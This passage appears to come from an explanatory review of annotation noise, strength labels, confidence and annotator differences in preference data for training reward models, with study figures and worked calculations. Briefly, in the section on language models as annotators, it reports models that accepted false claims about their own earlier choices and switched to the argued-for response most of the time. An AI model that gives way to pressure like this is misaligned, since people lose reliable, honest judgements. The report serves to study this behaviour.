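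We can solve that part of the problem by collecting repeated choices and comparing the later ones with each other. But however many we collect, they give only the product βΔ, so we would still need a separate measure of the gap Δ to find β.

People's values may also change while we are measuring them. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues argue in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* that people partly work out what a snack is worth to them as they choose, so earlier choices affect later ones. Some of what looks like noise in a session would then be a change in preference. A third presentation can also help distinguish the two. If Maya switches from crisps to nuts by mistake, she will probably go back to crisps the next time, but if she now prefers nuts, she will probably choose them again.

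Pushing a choice by a known amount can also distinguish a small gap from a noisy choice. Careful Maya (β of 2, gap of 0.5) and careless Maya (β of 1, gap of 1) both choose lentil 73% of the time. If we make tomato more attractive by 0.5, that rate falls to 50% for careful Maya but only to 62% for careless Maya. *Intertemporal choice reflects value comparison rather than self-control* also reports that people's less confident decisions were easier to shift with a manipulation that encouraged patience.

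When two choices start out equally consistent, the one that shifts more in response to a push has the smaller reward gap between its options. The published result compares less confident decisions with more confident ones, which were more consistent to begin with, so it doesn't make this comparison. The method also needs a push that is worth the same amount of reward each time. A discount on the soup might work, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for two answers to a medical question.

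The most convincing approach seems to be changing the noise while keeping the value fixed, as Enke and Graeber did with their algebraic lotteries. An annotation project could show some pairs under time pressure or in a harder format and check whether confidence falls, which would show whether annotators notice the added noise. This test wouldn't turn a confidence rating on an ordinary pair into a value for β, since that rating would still depend on the gap in value between the two options.

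### When the judgement has a right answer

People may know how consistent they are without knowing how often they are right. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) gave 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals short descriptions of research ideas, without the methods or results. The experts assigned each idea one of four quality levels and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a judgement as correct if it matched the standing of the journal that had published the work.

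The experts were right 36.2% of the time on average, when guessing would give 25%. Over 384 ratings, the correlation between their confidence and correctness was only 0.056, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.273). Their average confidence was 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong. Among 174 junior researchers, who gave 2,530 ratings, the correlation was 0.095, which was statistically significant but still very small.

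These figures don't rule out some insight among the experts. If the ratings are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the experts' correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.16, so their insight could be as good as the juniors' or slightly better. The pooled figure also mixes people who use the confidence scale differently. In addition, a near miss counted as just as wrong as confusing the best journals with the worst, although the experts agreed on rough quality better than on exact levels. Gong and colleagues call the journal's standing a proxy for how the field evaluates work, since good ideas sometimes end up in minor journals.

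But the descriptions did contain some information about which cases were easier to judge. Language models fine-tuned on publication records were up to 59.2% accurate on the same ideas, and their confidence averaged about 7 percentage points higher when they were right. The models had learned from thousands of labelled examples, whereas an editor rarely finds out where a rejected idea ended up and so has little chance to learn which of their judgements to trust.

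These results are consistent with the snack experiments, because the two kinds of study compared confidence with different things. Folke and colleagues compared it with a person's own later choices, while Gong and colleagues compared it with a journal's decision. An editor who always underrates interviews and case studies would give the same low rating next month, so high confidence would correctly predict the repeated rating even though the rating was wrong.

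Comparisons of chatbot answers involve both kinds of judgement. When two answers differ only in tone, the annotator's own taste is the standard, and the evidence from snacks and lotteries is the better guide. In the medicine pair, one answer is safe regardless of what the annotator thinks. An annotator who misremembers the dose may feel certain and choose the dangerous answer every time, even though they would want the safe one if they knew the facts. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the error, and the annotator's confidence would make the choice look especially trustworthy.

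## How stable and informative are strength labels in language-model data?

Researchers who collect strength labels on chatbot answers rarely show an annotator the same pair twice, so there is much less direct evidence about how stable those labels are than there is for choices between snacks or lotteries.

### Asking again after three days

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. They could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or the two "about the same". Ten people came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

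| First label | Preferred the same answer again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% | 60% to 84% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% | 41% to 74% |

The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, so its 95% interval runs from −7 to 37. Strong preferences could be far more stable than slight ones, or no more stable. The interval is probably too narrow, because its calculation assumes that the 75 repeats are independent, but they came from only ten people. The researchers would have needed about 150 repeats of each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

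The scoring also favours the stronger label. Moving one step, from "slightly better" to "about the same", counts as a miss, just like switching to the other answer. Someone who started at "much better" has to move two steps to miss.

A larger study might confirm the difference, but that wouldn't show that the labels identify pairs with a larger reward gap or less noise. The careless version of Maya repeated her choice more often after confident days than after unconfident ones, although her reward gap and noise never changed. Strength labels could produce a difference of several points in the same way.

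The researchers found the slight preferences too inconsistent and used only the 291 "much better" preferences, out of 673, to train and test their reward model. This may have given them cleaner data, but 29 repeats are a weak basis for dropping more than half of the preferences. About 18% of the judgements in the study were ties, so someone answering at random would pick the same side again about 41% of the time. The slight preferences were probably more consistent than that. If so, they still contain some information, and a learner could give them less weight instead of discarding them.

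### Predicting another annotator's choice

Khorasani and colleagues ran a much larger test on HelpSteer3, using different annotators instead of repeated judgements. For each pair with at least three judgements, they excluded each annotator's judgement in turn. If the remaining annotators all preferred the same response, the researchers averaged their strength scores, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", and checked whether the excluded annotator also preferred that response. They fixed the strength bands and the criteria for success in advance.

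| Average strength from the other annotators | Judgements set aside | Preferred the same response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.6 points higher in the top band than in the bottom one (95% interval 3.0 to 4.3, allowing for pairs that share a prompt). In a larger part of the data, with 57,566 judgements, the difference was 4.2 points. So in this dataset, strong labels from some annotators predict which response another annotator prefers.

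The two rows of 100% are less impressive than they look because they follow from Wang and colleagues' filter, which removes pairs whose three most similar scores are more than 2 apart. Suppose two annotators score a response 1 and 2. A third annotator who prefers the other response must score this one −1 or lower, which is at least 3 away from the 2, so the filter would remove the pair. A dissenter can remain only if both of the others said "slightly better".

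All the disagreements in the table must therefore come from pairs of that kind. The average strength in the bottom band is 1.23, which implies that about 54% of its judgements come from such pairs. Agreement on those pairs alone is then about 93%.

The audit therefore can't show how often annotators contradict a strong label before filtering, when they certainly disagree more. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues measured agreement on direction and strength together, using a form of κ that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Agreement was 0.489 for the raw scores and 0.843 after the same kind of filtering. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports lower values, 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. Repeating the audit on unfiltered judgements would be a much better test.

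Khorasani and colleagues' result applies only when the remaining annotators agree. It doesn't show that the labels are equally spaced, since agreement could rise with strength whether the labels stood for gaps of 1, 2 and 3 or of 1, 2 and 10. It also doesn't show that a label can serve as a calibrated probability. Neither this result nor the Llama 2 accuracy figures for each label can distinguish a larger reward gap from a gap that is larger relative to the noise.

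### One person's noise and disagreement between people

Asking the same person a question again shows how noisy their answers are, while asking someone else also brings in differences in taste.

Suppose Anna prefers the first of two answers 88% of the time. Two of her judgements will then agree 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of the time. She will also agree 79% of the time with a colleague who has the same tastes and the same noise. If the colleague has the opposite taste and prefers the first answer only 12% of the time, each will still agree with themselves 79% of the time, but they will agree with each other only 21% of the time.

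In general, if two people prefer the first answer with probabilities p and q, then

average self-agreement − agreement with each other = (p − q)².

If two people agree with each other less often than they agree with themselves, they must differ in either taste or noise. An annotation project could test for this by showing annotators a few hundred pairs a second time, as long as they have forgotten their first answers.

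Unless the same person judges a pair more than once, researchers can only guess whether disagreement comes from noise or from different standards. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers attribute most of their model's remaining errors to ambiguous pairs. They may be right, but the experts could also each be consistent but have different standards. Agreement was highest on law and regulation (a κ of 0.503) and lowest on the arts (0.348), where we expect tastes to differ most.

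A model trained on these labels could also score above 71.4%, which they treat as a practical upper limit. Suppose that in every pair, 83% of experts would prefer the same report. Two experts would then agree about 72% of the time, but a model that always chose the more popular report would match a single expert 83% of the time.

Some disagreements are about the strength of a preference rather than its direction. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) analyzes judgments from five people who compared 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed fairly well, with an average κ of 0.68. Either their judgments of close pairs were noisy, or some people needed a larger difference than others before naming a winner.

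### Annotators who miss a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone else changes their answer. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For ten of the pairs, they then saw one response on its own, under a heading that identified it as the one they had judged better, and explained why. In four of those ten cases, it was the response they had rejected.

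People did not point out the swap in 182 of 200 cases (91%, 95% interval 86% to 94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps.

People can miss a swap and still have a preference. The page showed only one response, so to notice the swap they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, their explanations drew on the response they had originally chosen, even though they didn't object. In another 21%, they praised features of the response that had been swapped in, and in 35.5% their explanations were too vague to match to either one. The experiment doesn't show how often people would reverse their choice if they saw both responses again.

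The 21% are a good reason to distrust written justifications. HelpSteer3 asks annotators for a sentence or two explaining each choice, but a fluent explanation doesn't prove that the preference behind it was strong, or even that the person held it. Accepting a swap may also change the preference. Wu cites an experiment in which people's manipulated choices between faces carried over into their later choices.

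We don't know whether stated strength or confidence would have predicted who noticed, because participants recorded only their choice. Wu argues that close calls are the most vulnerable, but Wu's evidence comes from language models. In that work, a "strong" preference means that the model's choice matched the human label in the dataset, so it isn't a report of strength either.

Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels reversed at random. For the smaller of the two models, reversing 30% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points, but reversing about 16% halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. The larger model's gap halved when about 33% were reversed.

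The Bradley–Terry model predicts something similar. If annotators prefer one response 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2. Reversing 16% of their choices at random lowers the 88% to 76%, and the log-odds to 1.1. The added noise shrinks the learned reward gap even though the annotators' underlying preferences haven't changed, and an accuracy check would hardly reveal the shrinkage.

### Is there always a preference to measure?

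Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of the answers annotators give don't reflect a preference. People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, and they form other opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The researchers expect the same when annotators judge whether a chatbot was harmful, neutral or appropriate, but accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences.

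The evidence comes from two datasets in which people rated single items from 0 to 100. Two ratings counted as inconsistent if the same person gave them to very similar items and they differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM, which covers chatbot conversations, and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms, which covers harmful requests. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

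The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person had given clearly different ratings to exactly the same exchange. They attributed 25 to the person having no real preference and 14 to the person forming one on the spot. These shares don't generalize to all annotations, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. It's also hard to tell from two ratings why they differ.

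Ratings of single items may be less stable than comparisons. If Ben becomes stricter during the afternoon and takes 20 points off every rating, his choice between any two answers stays the same. Such a shift wouldn't explain ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting, though, unless he was using the scale very erratically.

The strongest objection Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that a richer noise model could account for all this, such as one that gives each annotator and each item a separate parameter. They reply that a person with no preference needs different treatment from one whose preference is weak or depends on the wording. Choices alone can't always distinguish these cases. Someone with no preference (a gap of zero) and someone with a real preference who chooses at random (a β of zero) would both split their choices 50–50.

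A strength report could help here if people without a preference reliably chose "slightly better" or a tie. The ratings of the greeting are discouraging because they reached the top of the scale, even though it is hard to have any view on a greeting. The analysis uses only ratings, not separate reports of strength or confidence, so it doesn't test whether people could have flagged their own unstable answers.

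In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators also rated the requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement on 18.6% of prompts. Averaging over more annotators would not remove this kind of bias, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent ones would produce a better reward model.

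### Language models as annotators

Many projects now use language models instead of people to judge answers. A model can judge the same pair hundreds of times and will give a confidence score whenever the prompt asks for one, but these scores are often close to useless.

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark psychology assignments from three British universities. Each model gave a mark and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The researchers checked the confidence scores on 153 assignments, which each model marked under 27 different prompts. They also had each model mark 165 assignments five times with the same prompt.

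| Model | Average confidence | Standard deviation of confidence | Share of answers giving the most common value | Correlation of confidence with size of error | Standard deviation of repeated marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 5.4 | 56% | −0.001 | 0.05 marks |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9 | 3.0 | 47% | 0.049 | 0.01 marks |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 3.1 | 39% | 0.113 | 0.73 marks |

Informative confidence scores would correlate negatively with error. For Claude the correlation was essentially zero, and for the other two it was slightly positive, so those two tended to be a little more confident when they were further from the human mark. Errors in the human marks would weaken any correlation, but they can't explain why the confidence scores barely varied. Corsi and colleagues left the confidence scores out of their analysis.

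The models gave almost the same mark every time, but their marks differed from the human ones by about 7 points on average, so most of their error was not noise that varies from run to run. They resemble the annotator who misremembers a dose and chooses the dangerous answer every time. The researchers had set the models' sampling temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness in what a model writes. Not all models are so consistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Llama 3.1's accuracy as a judge varied considerably between runs, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were relatively stable.

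A model's choice can also be easy to overturn in conversation. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected this claim, but the others accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its earlier answer gave only its choice, without any reasoning. In another test, the experimenter correctly described a model's choice but argued for the other response, and the typical model switched to that response 91% of the time.

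Stated confidence does no better when models compare two answers. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four open models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, on three sets of human preferences. A correct judgement came with higher stated confidence than a wrong one between 45% and 50% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

The same models did contain useful information about which judgements to trust. When Badshah and colleagues used the probability that a model assigned to its choice, the score was between 66% and 80%. It rose to between 69% and 82% when they showed the two answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities. Models have an advantage over human annotators for measuring noise, because we can read a model's choice probabilities directly but can estimate a person's only by asking many times. Even so, a choice probability gives only the product βΔ.

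Other studies find that stated confidence is badly calibrated. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were usually 90% to 100% confident but much less accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, though reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates. This pattern would appear if a model's confidence varied less than its accuracy across tests.

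*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) reports a clear exception. In the study, people and GPT-5 judged which of two short stories was closer to a third in themes and plot, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-5 gave the highest confidence score in 69 of 100 cases, and agreed with the human annotators on 92.8% of those. Its overall agreement was 81%, which implies about 55% agreement on the other 31 cases, barely better than guessing.

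Human confidence was informative too. When GPT-5 reported a confidence of 5, it agreed with 97.0% of the human judgements that also had a confidence of 5, and with noticeably fewer of those about which people were unsure. This is one of the few results showing that annotators' stated confidence predicts whether another judge will agree with them, although the task does not involve judging which story is better.

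The wording of the scale may explain why GPT-5's confidence was more useful here. The prompt defined 1 as stories "too similar to consistently tell apart" and 5 as a winner that was "explicitly and concretely more similar". The guidelines for people described the top two levels in almost the same way, as one story being "clearly and distinctly more similar". D K and Hatzel call these scores confidence, but anyone who followed the definitions would mostly have reported the size of the difference.

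## Do different people mean the same thing by "much better"?

Written definitions can make labels more useful, but they don't ensure that two people apply a label to the same differences. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) had seven people compare videos that six AI models had made from the same prompts. Annotators picked the better video and called it "much", "clearly" or "slightly" better. The instructions reserved "much better" for pairs where one video clearly succeeded and the other clearly failed on a core element of the prompt. The table shows how four annotators used the labels.

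| Annotator | Pairs judged | "Much better" | "Clearly better" | "Slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A co-author of the study | 750 | 56.5% | 25.9% | 17.6% |
| Mathematics background | 750 | 5.2% | 61.2% | 33.6% |
| Social sciences background | 750 | 37.5% | 21.6% | 40.9% |
| Visual art background | 147 | 62.6% | 20.4% | 17.0% |

The first three people judged the same 750 pairs, so the videos can't explain why the co-author said "much better" eleven times as often as the mathematician. The obvious explanation is that their thresholds differ. If so, we can't use the labels to compare their noise, because that calculation only works if both people have the same threshold.

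### Could they still share a threshold?

Noise could in principle produce the same pattern. If the co-author and the mathematician had the same thresholds and reward gaps but the co-author was noisier, the co-author's impressions would land far from zero more often. The co-author would then give extreme labels more often too.

The co-author judged all 750 pairs twice, so we can check this. If gaps and errors both follow bell curves, the co-author's impressions would have to be spread about 3.4 times as widely as the mathematician's to produce those shares of "much better". Almost all of that spread would be noise, so the co-author would pick the same video again at most 53% of the time. The co-author actually did so 89.7% of the time. Memory may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain a difference that large.

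Another possible explanation is that the co-author cares more, and so has larger reward gaps. If the two people shared the same thresholds, the co-author's gaps would have to be 3.4 times as large to fit the "much better" labels, but only 2.0 times as large to fit how often each person chose "clearly better" or stronger (82.4% for the co-author and 66.4% for the mathematician). No single ratio fits both, so at least one threshold must differ. This argument is weaker than the first because it depends on the assumed distribution of perceived gap sizes. If the sizes were spread evenly, the ratios would be 2.2 and 1.9, close enough that stronger tastes could explain most of the difference.

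Differences in label use matter even to someone who isn't interested in β. For one of their scoring methods, Inbasekar and colleagues weight each judgement by 3, 2 or 1 according to its label. Across the whole study, the co-author's average weight is 2.39 and the mathematician's is 1.72, so each of the co-author's judgements counts 39% more on average. Averaging labels from several people, as Khorasani and colleagues did in their audit of HelpSteer3, also treats a 3 from someone who rarely gives one the same as a 3 from someone who often does.

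People who use the labels differently could still agree about which video is better. Inbasekar and colleagues believe that their annotators did, but their evidence is weak. The mathematician agreed with one of the experts on 76.0% of the pairs they had both judged, compared with an average of 66.9% across annotators. That expert said "much better" in 28.7% of comparisons, more than five times the mathematician's rate, but every other annotator's label use differed from the mathematician's even more. The agreement between the mathematician and the co-author would be a far stronger test, and anyone could calculate it from the published judgements.

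### Response styles and shared reference cases

Some people favour the ends of a rating scale and others stay near the middle, whatever the question is about. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. A choice between two options avoids this problem because it has no extreme or middle answers to favour, but the problem returns when we ask how strong the preference is.

Experts have response styles too. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in Chinese painting rate works from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81% across specialists. Their comparisons agreed more closely than their ratings did (0.80 versus 0.70 on a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1).

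One remedy from survey research is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an invented person whom every respondent rates on the same scale as themselves. Suppose two people describe their trouble walking as "moderate", then read about a man who has to rest after 200 metres. The first calls his trouble "mild" and the second calls it "severe". We can infer that the first person has more trouble walking than the man and the second has less, even though both rated themselves "moderate".

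This inference assumes that each respondent uses the labels in the same way for the man as for themselves, and that both respondents picture the man's condition in the same way.

An annotation project could do something similar with anchor comparisons. It could copy some good answers, plant three factual errors in some copies and four in others, and have annotators compare each flawed copy with the original. They would almost always choose the original, so we would learn very little about noise from the choices alone, and the labels would be more useful.

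| | Says "much better" with three errors | Says "much better" with four errors | β, per error | Threshold for "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 27% | 73% | 2 | 3.5 errors |
| Ben | 50% | 73% | 1 | 3 errors |

Anna's log-odds of saying "much better" rise from −1 to 1 when we add an error, so her β is 2 per error. Ben's rise from 0 to 1, so his β is 1 per error. Each person's threshold cancels when we subtract, so we don't have to assume they share the same one. We can then calculate each threshold from the point where that person would say "much better" half the time.

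But this still assumes that annotators share the same rewards, though only on the anchor pairs instead of the whole dataset. If Anna is no more careful than Ben but minds errors twice as much, she will also get a β of 2 per error. The same problem arose with prices. Anna might also need a bigger difference in tone than in errors before she says "much better", and annotators may be less noisy when counting mistakes than when judging an essay. The project would also be paying for judgements from which the reward model learns almost nothing about which answers people like.

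Zhao and colleagues used real items as anchors. They chose paintings that the experts had rated similarly, pulled those paintings' scores towards their average ratings, and used the comparisons to place the rest. The scores from two methods of converting comparisons then differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without anchors.

The anchors clearly help to put the scores on one scale, but part of the improvement is built in because both methods were pulled towards the same anchor scores. The improvement also doesn't show that the experts mean the same thing by a 4. Choosing anchors because the experts agreed on their scores favours paintings for which the experts' scoring habits happened to give the same number, such as a masterpiece that everybody rates 5. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a scale the experts agree on, not a universal one.

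### A threshold for every annotator

A project without anchors could fit separate thresholds for each person in an ordinal model. This would stop the mathematician's rare "much better" from counting the same as the co-author's frequent one. We could still compare one person's noise on different prompts if their thresholds stay the same.

However, free thresholds remove the common unit, so the labels no longer show whether Anna is noisier than Ben.

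Free thresholds also need a lot of data from each person. The mathematician judged 750 pairs but said "much better" only about 39 times, and another annotator judged just 50 pairs.

Partial pooling is a compromise between one threshold for everyone and a separate one for each person. It treats people's thresholds as varying around a group average and pulls each person's estimate towards that average, less strongly when the person has supplied more data. Suppose the average threshold is 1 and thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the estimate from one person's answers alone is 2, with a standard error of 0.5, the pooled estimate is 1.5. With a standard error of 0.1, it is 1.96.

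*PEBS* (2026) applies this idea to people who score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Some stretch the scale, some compress it and some start from a higher baseline. The method gives each person their own stretch factor and baseline, and pulls both towards the group's values. Without this step, a reward model fits an average rater who may not resemble any real one.

Partial pooling should work well for that purpose, because a person's scores show directly how widely they use the scale. It is less helpful for separating noise from thresholds. Even if we had enough labels to know every βt exactly, we would still have to assume how much of the variation between people comes from β and how much from t.

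Suppose a pooled model assumes that β and the threshold t vary independently across people, and by the same proportion. If Anna's βt is twice Ben's, the model will estimate that her β and her threshold are each about 1.4 times his. If it instead assumes that thresholds barely vary, it will estimate that her β is almost twice his. More labels from Anna and Ben would not help us choose between these estimates. Anchor comparisons might, because they measure how much thresholds actually vary. A project could give anchor comparisons to a few dozen people and use the results to set how much the model assumes thresholds vary among everyone else.

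### Using only the order of a person's labels

We can avoid estimating thresholds if we don't try to measure how far apart the labels are. When Ben calls one preference "clear" and another "slight", we can take the first as larger, without saying how large either is or comparing them with Anna's.

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, works like this:

1. Group the comparisons by annotator.
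2. Divide each person's comparisons into small rankings, so that no two comparisons in a ranking have the same strength label. With only "clear" and "slight" on offer, a ranking holds at most one of each.
3. Put the stronger preference first and the weaker one second, and add a marker with a fixed reward gap of 0 at the bottom.
4. Train one reward model for everybody, so that its reward gaps make these rankings likely.

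The probability of a ranking comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. It picks the first item from the whole list, then the second from what is left. If the learned gaps are s for the "clear" preference and w for the "slight" one, the probability is

e^s / (e^s + e^w + 1) × e^w / (e^w + 1).

The 1 comes from the marker, since e^0 = 1. With a gap of s = 2 for the stronger preference and w = 1 for the weaker one, the ranking has probability 0.49. Swapping the two gaps lowers it to 0.22, so training favours a larger gap for the stronger preference. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of the two choices is 0.64 either way. A ranking with one comparison has probability e^s / (e^s + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry formula, so comparisons without a strength label can be mixed in.

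The method assumes that each person's stronger labels generally go with larger reward gaps, but it doesn't require different people to have the same thresholds. If someone's standards drift, a project can also group their labels by session. The method still assumes that everyone shares one reward function, and it doesn't help determine the reward scale.

It also learns little from the labels of people who nearly always use the same one. If Ben calls 90 of his preferences "clear" and 10 "slight", only ten rankings can contain both labels. The model trains on the other 80 comparisons as plain choices.

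Kaufmann and colleagues tested the benefit of grouping in simulations. They used response time as the signal of strength, on the theory that people decide faster when a preference is strong. They compared grouping with ranking everyone's response times together, and with a regression that assumes a fixed formula relating response time to reward gap. The table gives the correlation between the sizes of the learned and true reward gaps for simulated people who sometimes choose the worse option.

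| Use of response times | Everyone equally fast | People differ in speed |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| One formula for everyone | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Order across everyone | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Order within each person's answers | 0.66 | 0.68 |

When everyone was equally fast, the formula did best, as expected, because the simulation used the same formula to generate the times. When speeds differed, both the formula and ranking everyone's times together did much worse than ignoring response times. The paper's discussion puts ranking everyone's times together slightly above Bradley–Terry, but the figures put it below. Grouping by person improved the results greatly when speeds differed and did not worsen them when everyone was equally fast.

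These simulated people often differed several-fold in speed, so differences between real people might do less harm. But if strength labels vary between people as much as they did in the video study, pooling them as if they meant the same thing for everyone could be worse than discarding them.

### Stated strength, agreement and response time

The results were weaker with real annotators. On MultiPref, which has judgements from 227 crowdworkers, using stated strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points over Bradley–Terry (p = 0.414, with 30 random seeds), while using agreement among four annotators raised it by 3.0. Response times, again grouped by annotator, did poorly.

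The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.8 to 2.0 points for stated strength. So the labels could be useless or moderately useful for this purpose, but they are unlikely to be as useful as agreement.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small gain. People's reports of the strength of their preferences are noisy, and the method can build fewer rankings when one label dominates, because each ranking needs two different labels from the same person. That requirement protects against differences in how people use the scale. A finer scale might reduce the second problem, since a person choosing from seven labels would produce fewer ties. Kaufmann and colleagues also think response times may have failed because annotators were filling in strengths, categories and justifications as well, so the recorded time covered much more than the decision.

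Rankings with randomly assigned strengths still beat Bradley–Terry on held-out MultiPref data, although not on RewardBench 2. So some of the benefit on familiar data must come from the training method itself, which seems to reduce overfitting, rather than from annotators' strength reports.

The first of agreement's two drawbacks is cost, because each pair needs several annotators. With agreement scores, the method matched Bradley–Terry's final RewardBench 2 result with about 30% fewer pairs. But a project that normally buys one judgement for each of 100 pairs would need 280 judgements to get four for each of 70 pairs.

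The second drawback is that agreement mostly measures how often annotators choose one response over the other, so it can improve a reward model without separating β from the reward gap. The score also includes the stated labels, so annotators' habits in using those labels affect it, though less than they would with a single annotator.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Another approach is to drop the strength labels and ask a person to compare two preferences directly. If Ben prefers one poem to another, and one explanation of gravity to another, we can ask him which preference is stronger, and he doesn't need a threshold for "much better" to answer.

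Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use the weaker preference to set a margin for the stronger one. If s and w are the learned gaps for the stronger and weaker preferences, the loss is

−log σ(s − w).

Suppose s is 1 and w is 0.8. The push to widen the stronger gap is 1 − σ(0.2) = 0.45, compared with 0.27 under the plain loss. Training holds w fixed in this step because the model could otherwise also lower the loss by shrinking w, and would eventually reverse the weaker preference. To keep training stable, the researchers calculate w from a slowly changing copy of the model and restrict w to the range 0 to 10.

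This removes differences in scale use, but it doesn't determine the reward scale. If people make errors when they compare preferences, the natural model is that they call the first preference stronger with probability σ(β(Δ₁ − Δ₂)). Doubling every reward and halving β leaves this probability unchanged.

Language models, not people, were the source of all the labels in the experiments. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models score chatbot answers. In the first experiment, a preference counted as stronger if the difference between its two scores was larger. The second experiment paired 5,000 preferences at random and used GPT-4.1 to judge which one in each pair was stronger. GPT-4.1 called 7.9% of the pairs ties, which were discarded, and agreed with the scores on 75.4% of the rest.

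They trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B with DPO and had a separate reward model compare their answers with those of ordinary DPO.

| Method | Win rate, strength from scores | Win rate, strength from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Score difference as a weight | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Score difference as a margin | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Comparing preferences | 62.4% | 62.2% |

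(Only the last row uses GPT-4.1's labels. The weight and margin methods use the dataset's scores in both experiments.)

When strength came from scores, comparing preferences worked about as well as using the score differences themselves, which is encouraging because it used only the order of those differences. With GPT-4.1's labels, comparing preferences led by more than five points. Its accuracy at predicting which answer the dataset preferred was almost the same as ordinary DPO's, at 71.1% in the first experiment and 63.0% in the second.

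The five-point lead may come partly from extra training. The researchers made twice as many pairs of preferences as there were preferences, so their method, which compares preferences, made about twice as many updates as the others. When they trained the other methods for longer on the full dataset, none caught up. But in a separate trial with 7,500 preferences, comparing preferences won 57% of the time and score margins won 60% when every method made the same number of updates. The win rate for comparing preferences rose to 71% with twice as many updates and 77% with four times as many.

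The tests with deliberately noisy labels are also hard to interpret. When Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength labels with coin flips, the win rate fell, so the labels seem to carry useful information. In another test, they made errors more likely when two preferences were close in strength. At the highest noise setting, the label would correctly identify the stronger preference only 56% of the time, even when the two strengths differed by 4. Yet the win rate was 59%, slightly higher than the 56% win rate at the lowest noise setting. They take this as evidence that the method is robust to noise, but it could also mean that much of the remaining advantage over ordinary DPO in that test had little to do with strength.

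They tried a second way of building the dataset, in which every preference appears equally often as the stronger one. This raised accuracy on the dataset's own test pairs to 80.0%. But accuracy rose slightly further when they replaced the strength labels with coin flips, so they concede that the improvement may come from how they chose the pairs.

It is still unclear whether people can reliably judge which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator would have to read two prompts and four answers, and the two prompts might have nothing in common. The question put to annotators also needs careful wording. The instructions to GPT-4.1 define a stronger preference as one with a "large discrepancy" between the answers, "meaning the chosen response is clearly better". An annotator who concentrates on "clearly" could rank the spelling mistake above the dangerous dose of medicine, because the better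 answer is easier to identify in the spelling example.
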